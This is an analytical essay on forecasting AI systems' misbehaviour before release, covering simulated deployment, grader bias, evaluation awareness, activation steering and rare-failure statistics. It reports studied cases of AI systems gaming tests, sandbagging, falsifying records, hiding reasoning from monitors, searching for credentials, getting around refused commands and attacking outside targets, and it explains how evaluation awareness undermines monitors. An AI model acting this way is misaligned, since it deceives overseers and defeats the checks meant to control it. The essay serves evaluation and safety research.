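In the published rates for GPT-5.1's help with non-violent wrongdoing, two errors seem to have largely cancelled out. Replaying GPT-5's conversations gave a forecast of 21.3 per 100,000, only 10% below the observed rate of 23.6. But replaying GPT-5.1's own conversations gave 30.4, which suggests that the older conversations lowered the forecast by 30% while the simulated environment raised it by 29%. Some of this may be noise, since rates this low rest on a few dozen replies in a sample of 200,000. Both percentages are also calculated from the 30.4 figure, so a chance error in it would make the two effects look as though they cancel. Even so, a developer that saw only the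 10% error would not have known that either problem might exist. If it then fixed only the environment, its next forecast could get worse.

For GPT-5.4, the environment contributed much of the total error and was the main source of error in the categories with the largest errors. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because the simulation ran through different software from ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. OpenAI calls this good news, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict how its users will change. That seems right, but only results from later releases can show whether the fix worked.

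If the simulated environment distorts the rates for the old and new chatbots by the same factor, the developer can correct for this by multiplying the old chatbot's real rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. For harassment, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0 and its simulated rate was 37.6, while GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5. Multiplying 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its observed rate of 63.4 than the simulated rate was. Across the nine categories, this correction lowers the median error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.25. It helps much less for GPT-5.2 and slightly raises the median error for GPT-5.1.

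### What the team fixed in advance

Researchers preregister a study by depositing their predictions and methods with a registry, so that they can't adjust either to suit the results. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes.

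They then found two errors in what they had registered. They had miscalculated the baseline derived from the older tests. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, when it was 267.7. Correcting the errors made both baselines stronger. The p-values changed as follows, with lower values favouring the simulation:

| Version of the analysis | Against the previous release's rates | Against the older tests |
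|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The mistyped rate explains essentially all of the rise from 0.20 to 0.66. It alone had made the simulation look better on average than the previous release's rates.

The final p-value for the comparison with the older tests is still below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that nobody should call the result confirmatory. Researchers who have seen their results may search harder for mistakes that hurt them than for mistakes that help them. Both corrections made the team's own method look worse, so this bias is unlikely to explain the result. The older tests were also a rather weak basis for comparison, because the fitted line that converted their results into a rate used only three earlier releases in each category. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult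 prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 bad replies per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

The April forecasts are a fair test of the method, because nobody could have tuned them to the outcomes. But only the March forecasts existed in time to inform a decision about releasing GPT-5.4, and they did not significantly beat either baseline.

### The same grader on both sides

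The same automated graders scored the simulated and real replies. This makes the two rates comparable, but the graders' mistakes may not show up in the comparison.

Suppose a grader catches a fraction *c* of bad replies and wrongly flags a fraction *w* of good ones. If the true rate is *r*, the measured rate is

$$m=c\,r+w\,(1-r).$$

Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. If the true rate of bad replies is 10 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use, the grader flags about 18 per 100,000 in each. The two measured rates match, but both are 80% too high. If the next release misbehaves twice as often, the measured rate rises only from 18 to 26, because the number of false alarms stays about the same. This hides part of the change and makes a forecast of "no change" look more accurate than it is.

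Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier releases, so there is some independent reason to trust them. But OpenAI has doubts about at least one category, fabricated facts. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that release, it suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms in this category, possibly more for one chatbot than for another. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the grader for this category is known to be less precise.

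For the deception categories, graders also read the chatbot's written reasoning, because the final answer alone often isn't enough to tell a lie from a mistake. If a later chatbot's reasoning reveals less, graders will miss more deception in both the simulation and real use, and the two measured rates may still match. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts.

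The choice of conversations can hide errors in a similar way. OpenAI analyses only the conversations of users who allow it to use their data to improve its systems. If the chatbot behaves worse with other users, neither the forecast nor the observed rate will show it.

### Trying it with other people's conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two releases would misbehave less in a given category,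 they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI systems. They found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat forecasts and the real rates, and 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11. They call the forecasts surprisingly accurate, which is fair given how old the conversations are. But with that margin of error, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000, so few release decisions could be based on the forecast alone.

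WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. But for the six categories most closely connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were on average about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, so they gave few opportunities for misbehaviour that arises midway through a long task.

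Outside researchers usually can't see a chatbot's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the deception categories and others like them rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

They also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 systems from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 systems that also appeared in results from Petri, an auditing tool that invents its own conversations, the two methods gave almost the same ranking. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly pick up ordinary faults, such as poor refusals and made-up facts, even though Petri's designers wanted it to find rarer and more serious ones. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's systems. They had no rates from actual deployment for the other companies' systems, so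 the agreement is only between two tests, and they couldn't check which faults either one predicts after release.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

A coding agent's deployment is harder to simulate because the agent acts as well as talks. It may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. The developer can't restore the whole outside world to the state it was in when the original task ran, and it can't safely run an unreleased agent on live systems, since the agent might do the damage the test is meant to predict.

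Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could look up what the tools had returned in the original task and in other tasks, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and read some network services without changing them. To test realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

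It is encouraging that a simulation can fool a judge, but one that looks realistic can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself tests the rates more directly, and OpenAI reports that the simulated rates roughly matched the real ones within the margin of error. That test doesn't cover an agent that works in a new way. The record of the original task helps the simulator most when the new agent makes the same requests as the old one, and Williams and colleagues accept that it helps less when the new agent takes a very different path. The simulation may therefore be least realistic for large changes in behaviour, which developers most need to foresee.

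OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor looked for actions of "severity 3" or higher, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the data are compatible with a true reduction of about 30% to 69%. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

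OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary, cites the result to support its claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. In the longer system card, the company calls the result a sign of risk inside OpenAI and warns against treating it as a direct measure of safety for outside users, who use the agent differently.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks is sensible because many faults in the simulation will affect both, but some may affect them unequally. The monitor relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less, so part of the fall in flags could be because the monitor detects less of Astra's misbehaviour. Astra also showed signs of recognising that the simulation was a test more often than Sol did. But Astra did better on tests that count actions. In one, Sol tried to get around a refused command in 5% of attempts and Astra in none.

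### Were later forecasts checked?

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, warning that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. In July, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates of misbehaviour because the simulation had changed too much. It promised to prioritise such comparisons in future.

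OpenAI's forecast for harassment fell from about 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although a side-by-side simulation of the two systems found no significant difference. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI simulates and grades conversations. If the method changes with every release, a developer can't build a track record unless it also keeps running the old method or applies the new method to saved replies.

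OpenAI checked the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, where most errors were within sampling noise, and 1.5 for the other kinds of misbehaviour, where several were too large to be noise. This suggests that the environment has improved, at least for disallowed content. The check did not test whether old conversations resemble new ones.

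The closest thing to a check against later behaviour is in coding, where the simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports increases of "similar magnitude" in its employees' real use, but gives no figures for the comparison. Some of the replayed tasks also came from an earlier version of Sol, so the simulation was only partly a forecast. For Astra, the card includes no rate of severity-3 actions in real use to compare with the simulated rate.

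### How far beyond the observations does this reach?

The evidence bears most directly on predictions about a new AI system. Williams and colleagues made three comparisons, each between forecasts for one GPT-5 release, based on its predecessor's conversations, and that release's observed behaviour. For ordinary chat and fairly common misbehaviour, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, though a few errors were much larger. The observations came from later weeks, after some drift in what people asked, so the comparisons also tested predictions about a later sample of the same use. A developer replacing one chatbot with a similar successor has some reason to expect similar accuracy, but should compare it with the accuracy of using the previous release's rate as the forecast.

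There is less evidence that the method works under new conditions. WildChat gives some idea of how accuracy falls when the conversations come from different people and a different year. Williams and colleagues say their results do not show that the method would work if a system's capabilities changed suddenly.

In every comparison, the team counted bad replies both in simulated deployment and after release. It never measured what happened to the people who received them.

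The developer that wants to connect its chatbot to email would learn little about the new risk from replaying its old conversations, because nobody in them asked the chatbot to read or send mail. It could learn more by collecting some real mailboxes, with their owners' permission, and simulating the email tool. But simulating tools is the least tested part of the method, and the developer would have no earlier email release to check the predicted rate of misbehaviour against.

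## What does agreement show if an AI system can tell a test from real use?

A test can reassure a developer just because the AI system behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a system recognises 99% of test cases as tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. It misbehaves in 2% of the cases it takes to be real and never in the others. During the test, it takes 1% of cases to be real, so its misbehaviour rate in testing is 0.02%. After release, it takes 95% of conversations to be real, so it misbehaves in 1.9% of all conversations, 95 times the test rate. A test of 1,000 cases would have an 82% chance of finding no misbehaviour.

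Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a system's ability or tendency to recognise tests. A developer that had measured both the test rate and the deployment rate might try to correct for evaluation awareness by multiplying the next system's test rate by 95, the ratio between the two. If the next system takes 99.9% of test cases for tests but is otherwise identical, its test rate falls to 0.002% and the corrected forecast is 0.19%, while the real rate is still 1.9%. The developer would see a tenfold improvement in the test when nothing had changed for users. If an earlier system rarely recognised tests, its test rate may have matched its deployment rate closely, but that match would not show that the rates could differ for a successor that recognises tests often.

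Let *d* be the share of cases that a system takes for tests, *h*<sub>T</sub> the probability that it misbehaves in such a case, and *h*<sub>R</sub> the probability that it misbehaves in a case it takes for real. If the test cases otherwise resemble real use, then

$$r_{\text{use}}-r_{\text{test}}=(d_{\text{test}}-d_{\text{use}})(h_R-h_T).$$

In the example, the gap is 0.94 × 0.02, or 1.88 percentage points. It disappears if the system classifies the same share of test cases and real conversations as tests, or if its behaviour doesn't depend on that classification.

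A system may also behave worse in a test than in real use if it thinks nothing real is at stake. OpenAI reports in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, including offering malicious code to open-source projects. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But the institute adds that other companies' systems have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting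 out of bounds. A system that attacks only targets it believes are simulated could therefore still attack real ones by mistake.

### Three measures of recognition

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. First, they had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the record of a conversation or task and classify it as real use or a test. Second, they used an automated monitor to search the system's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend). Third, they used another monitor to look for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee the work.

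| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The traditional tests included exam questions, coding tasks, and tests for deception and cheating. The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it wrongly flagged as tests came from users who were trying out the chatbot's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

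None of these measures is *d*, because a system may be able to identify a test when asked without considering the question while it works, or may recognise a test and write nothing about it. For GPT-5.2, detection when asked was nearly 100% in every group of tests, but stated awareness was 1.2% in one of the groups of alignment tests. The share of that group it recognised as tests while working could be almost anywhere between those figures.

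Studies of AI systems' internal workings suggest that the systems can also hold information about testing that doesn't appear in their answers when someone asks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Given one example from a test and one from deployment, the best probe could tell which was which about 86% of the time. In another experiment, rewriting the prompts ruined a model's answers about whether it was in a test, but a probe trained on the original format still separated test and deployment prompts almost perfectly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the presence of this information inside a model doesn't reliably predict whether the model will mention a test or how much the information will affect its output.

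Metagaming is broader than recognising a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that was told not to use code for a calculation. It reasoned that a monitor might notice if it did, and decided to obey. Such a system needn't have any view on whether it is in a test. It might behave well wherever it expects someone to check its work, and badly when it handles confidential data that it thinks nobody will log. If the developer compared its tests with monitored conversations, the rates of bad behaviour could agree perfectly without showing how the system behaves in unmonitored ones.

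Evaluation awareness can also grow without anyone training for it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a stage of training meant to make o3, an earlier OpenAI system, more capable. Stated awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during that stage, even though it included no alignment tests. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable successor will recognise tests at the same rate as its predecessor.

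### What do equal detection rates establish?

Simulated deployment, which uses a new system to replay real conversations, should make tests harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to replay its own real conversations, all three measures came within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. A difference of that size has little effect on the rate of misbehaviour when detection is rare. For example, if the invented system took 14% of simulated conversations and 5% of real ones for tests, it would misbehave in 1.7% of the simulated conversations and 1.9% of the real ones.

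Similar detection rates therefore remove one known difference between the test and deployment. They are also good evidence that GPT-5.2 found few signs of a test in the replayed conversations, since the same detector flagged almost every traditional test but few of these conversations. However, Williams and colleagues made this comparison using one system and its own past conversations, and a new system may notice things its predecessor missed.

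In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI puts less weight on the last figure because the traffic came from a mix of systems. It prefers its realism test, in which Sol picked Astra's simulated ending as the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to an even split. But Astra may detect flaws that Sol misses. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either system had stated awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's advantage, though unstated awareness still could.

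Equal average rates can also hide a difference in the most dangerous tasks. Suppose 1 coding task in 100 gives an agent the chance to do serious damage. If the simulated tools respond oddly in those tasks, the agent may recognise all of them as tests, along with 4% of the others. It then recognises about 5% of simulated tasks as tests, and it could mistake the same share of real tasks for tests, but the damage will never appear in the simulation. A developer could look for this by comparing the rates separately for the most dangerous tasks.

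A larger gap remains if misbehaviour depends on a cue or opportunity that ordinary conversations lack. A system might misbehave only once it has an administrator's password, or only after it reads that the developer plans to replace it. If nobody has put it in that position, replayed conversations will look entirely real and their results will match real use, but the behaviour will appear in neither the replays nor real use. To test for such behaviour, a developer has to construct the situation, and systems recognise constructed situations as tests most easily.

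### Low rates in tests of GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and sabotage, examined a near-final version of Astra in six constructed environments. In one, Astra had to label data for research on the welfare of AI systems. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 attempts (0.17%), whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests, Astra stated that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% when it used the most reasoning. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the three days available for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment or misalignment.

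It may seem surprising that Apollo drew so little from such a large difference. Suppose that Astra falsified labels only when it took the task for real. If it took 41.1% of the labelling attempts for tests, it falsified labels in 0.17 ÷ 0.589, or about 0.29%, of the attempts it took for real. That is still very low. But if it also recognised many tests without saying so, and took 99% of the attempts for tests, the figure would be 17%. Apollo's result is therefore reassuring only to someone who believes that Astra usually writes down what it recognises. (The 41.1% also covers all six environments, and the share may have been different in the labelling task.)

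OpenAI gives several reasons for doubting that Astra's written reasoning is complete. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, and can accomplish more without writing any. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately less, which occasionally let it escape a monitor that read only that reasoning. When OpenAI told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without being caught. OpenAI notes that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitors, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It still concludes in its safety overview that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a system's reasoning.

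A fall in stated awareness of testing is therefore ambiguous. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report results from a test that pressed o3 to falsify records. Between late capabilities training and release, metagaming (reasoning about oversight) fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

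*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same doubt about one of OpenAI's most favourable results for Astra, which is that Astra may have recognised the test. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden route to the answer in the surrounding software. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the forbidden route in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. According to OpenAI's monitor, Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about the planted trap. That counts somewhat against the post's explanation, although the monitor had access only to what the two systems wrote.

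### Beam and the limits of stated awareness

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence to support a more general claim, that tests can reliably measure Beam's behaviour before release. Reflection calls this property "evaluability". The company publishes the parameters of its AI systems, and Beam is its first release. An automated monitor checked Beam's reasoning and replies for stated awareness of being tested, both during safety tests and when Beam answered "deployment" prompts. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to trick Beam into breaking its rules, where it stated awareness more often.

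The comparison can help find contrived tests, since a much higher rate in one test would be a warning. A similar rate is weaker evidence, because GPT-5.2 said little about testing in some tests that it could identify almost perfectly when asked. Reflection acknowledges that silence doesn't show that a system is unaware. Its "deployment" prompts also came from old WildChat conversations, so they may differ a lot from what Beam's users will ask. Running Williams and colleagues' detector on both sets of replies would have shown whether Beam could tell them apart when asked.

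### Changing the system's representation of a test

Researchers can test more directly whether recognition affects behaviour by changing it inside the system. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ mainly in whether they suggest a test, and use the differences between the activations to find a direction, *v*, that goes with being tested. In a technique called steering, they then change the activations, *x*, while the model works:

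$$\tilde{x}=x+\lambda v.$$

A negative λ suppresses the representation of a test, and a positive one strengthens it. Researchers can do a sensitivity analysis by running the same test with and without steering. The change in misbehaviour indicates how much the result depends on the system recognising the test. If steering made the invented system recognise 50% of test cases as tests instead of 99%, the misbehaviour rate in the test would rise from 0.02% to 1%, and the developer would know that the original result was unsafe to rely on.

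*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* describes such an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. The researchers steered three of its layers at once, which changed how often it complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, by 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions had no such effect, so the change did not come merely from disturbing the model. The experiment shows that recognising a test can affect safety results, but developers can't use a small model's response to deliberately harmful requests to predict how large the effect will be in their own systems.

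Anthropic has run similar experiments on its much larger Claude systems before release. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it used pairs of phrases that presented a scenario as fictional or real. Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that suppressing the system's representation of being tested sometimes increased misbehaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and had limited effects on its other evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic accepted that the system might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its tests suggested.

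*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary by hugobowne, reports that suppressing the representation in Claude Mythos Preview again increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with the representation suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. This is more informative than a low rate of misbehaviour in tests alone, because it shows that the advantage over earlier systems persists under at least this much interference with the model's recognition of tests.

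The conclusion depends on what the steering removed. Mowshowitz reports that, in Opus 4.6, steering reduced stated awareness but had much less effect on unstated awareness. If the invented system stopped mentioning tests but still recognised 99% of test cases as tests, its misbehaviour would stay at 0.02%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that recognition didn't matter. A rise in misbehaviour after steering, with random directions as a control, is therefore stronger evidence than no change. Strong steering can also damage a system. For one steering experiment on an open OpenAI model, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) leaves out results from settings where more than 10% of the model's code was invalid.

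### Does awareness have to change behaviour?

A system can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. In that case, *h*<sub>R</sub> equals *h*<sub>T</sub> in the equation for the gap, and the test rate is right however often the system recognises tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and they found it alongside both good and bad behaviour. Reasoning about a test does not always make a system behave better in it. In one test, o3 could see that a high score would block its release. Between its abilities training and its release, metagaming in that test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of attempts, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

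Some apparent awareness of being tested may have a more innocent explanation. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, another LessWrong post, disputes the transcripts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published as examples. At least one is a weak example of unprompted metagaming, because the question put to o3 was about whether developers were overseeing it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* suggests that evaluation awareness is linked to sycophancy, or excessive agreement, because steering a model towards sycophancy increased that awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. A system that tries to give researchers what they seem to expect could misbehave more in a test designed to provoke misbehaviour than with ordinary users.

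Anthropic also replied that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and that it may do the same when a real user asks for something harmful. If so, suppressing the representation removes a protection that would also work after release, and the rise in misbehaviour overstates the danger. Mowshowitz remarks that this should not be very hard to test. A developer could replay real attempts at misuse and measure how active the representation is. If it is as active as in the tests, and suppressing it increases cooperation just as much, Anthropic's explanation gains support. If it is mostly inactive, the system is more likely to help real users do harm than its ordinary test results suggest.

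These replies give good reason not to treat every sign of awareness as proof that a test has failed. But whether awareness changes behaviour has to be measured for each system and each kind of misbehaviour. Suppressing the representation had little effect on deception in Mythos Preview, but in Claude Opus 4.7, released later, it increased deception more sharply than in any earlier Claude.

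## Can a match on common failures support a prediction about rare ones?

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts because the faults were common enough to count. Developers also worry about failures so rare that a test never produces one, such as an email chatbot that sends a user's savings to a fraudster. On a service that answers a billion requests a day, a failure that occurs once in 100 million replies will happen about ten times a day.

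### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer tests *n* independent requests and finds no failures. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a clean sample of 1 million conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Its chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million is

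$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

The developer would need to test about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure even once. Accurately forecasting a more common failure, such as harassment, wouldn't reduce that number, because the calculation depends only on the rare failure's rate and how many conversations the developer tests.

Williams and colleagues did a similar calculation for kinds of misbehaviour not yet named. They had about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, and assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their automated audit would detect any that appeared at least ten times. If a new kind occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies, the sample should contain about 20 examples, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. With ten kinds at that rate or above, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is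 at most 5%. The audit found nothing new, so on these assumptions any new kind of misbehaviour was probably rarer than 2.86 per 100,000. On a service with a billion replies a day, a fault just below that threshold would occur more than 28,000 times a day.

The weakest assumption is that the audit finds every kind of failure that appears ten times. Williams and colleagues support it with a single case, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found in a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% level, with an audit that finds only 5% of such failures. To show at the same level that the audit finds at least 95% of them, the team would need to plant about 60 different failures and find them all. The investigator used by Sheshadri and colleagues missed many of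 the behaviours they had planted, so this audit might also miss some.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Makers of self-driving cars faced the same problem earlier. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), found that clear statistical evidence would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test driving alone was not a practical way to establish safety.

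In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. From RAND's graph, he estimated that 1 million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

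Bishop's proposal divides the rare event into two parts:

$$\text{deaths per mile}=\text{crashes per mile}\times\text{deaths per crash}.$$

The test measures the crash rate, and the seat belts and airbags are a reason to expect the share of crashes that are fatal to stay the same. That share might still change, even under the conditions Thomas wanted. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes over some distance, 10 of them fatal, and a driverless fleet covering the same distance avoids 500 of the minor crashes but none of the fatal ones. The fleet crashes half as often, but the same number of people die.

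A developer can use the same reasoning for some rare failures of its email chatbot. If the chatbot sends 1 message in 10,000 to the wrong person, and 1 message in 1,000 contains something ruinous, such as bank details, then about 1 message in 10 million will send ruinous information to the wrong person. The developer can estimate both rates from fairly small samples, but it has to assume that the chatbot misaddresses messages containing bank details as often as other messages. To check this, it would need to test at least 30,000 messages that contain bank details, because by the rule of three, a smaller test couldn't rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 even if it found no errors. Testing for the combined failure directly would take 30 million ordinary messages. The rate of misaddressed messages won't help the developer predict thefts by fraudsters who hide instructions in incoming messages,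 because those thefts have a different cause.

### Making the rare failures common

If the developer can produce the dangerous conditions deliberately, it can test them far more often than they occur in real use and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. As before, let *p(s)* be the share of real requests of kind *s*, and *h(s)* the probability of failure on one of them. If the developer draws its test requests with different shares, *q(s)*, the true rate is

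$$r=\sum_s p(s)\,h(s)=\sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,h(s).$$

It therefore multiplies each failure in the test by *p(s)*/*q(s)* before taking the average.

For example, suppose 1 real request in 100,000 involves a message with hidden instructions, and the chatbot obeys 1% of them. The true failure rate is 1 in 10 million, so an ordinary sample of 1 million requests will probably contain no failures. If the developer instead tests 10,000 requests and puts hidden instructions in half of them, it will see about 50 failures. Each gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, and the estimate is

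$$\frac{50\times 0.00002}{10{,}000}=10^{-7},$$

which is the right answer from a hundredth of the requests.

The correction is only as accurate as the developer's value for *p*. If hidden instructions are ten times as common as the developer believes, the estimate will be ten times too low, however many tests it runs. A kind of request that the developer leaves out of the test adds nothing to the estimate, even if it causes most of the failures. Williams and colleagues suggest adding this sort of sampling to simulated deployment, but warn that it won't be enough if the danger comes from a new ability that old conversations don't bring out.

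Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on rare failures that ordinary tests would almost never show. They used three tiny language models and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. A model "failed" when it chose one particular word or word fragment to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion random texts of each kind through each model to find the true probabilities. They then picked 256 outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

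Two importance-sampling methods searched for texts that made the model more likely to produce the chosen output. Both were more accurate on average than the alternatives that didn't search. The method that treats each word's influence separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that allows for combinations of words did better on the larger ones. This suggests that the best method for a toy system may not be the best for a commercial one. Accuracy also varied considerably with the kind of text.

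Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other outputs. This favoured the methods, because a developer facing a real catastrophe wouldn't have those probabilities. Wu and Hilton also point out that importance sampling needs examples of the failure, which may be impossible to find. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. A chatbot with a backdoor that only a secret password opens would pose much the same problem.

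A chatbot can also give different replies to the same request, so a request that looks safe after one try may not be. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small open systems on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely reply, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied replies to each, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. For the safest system, Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

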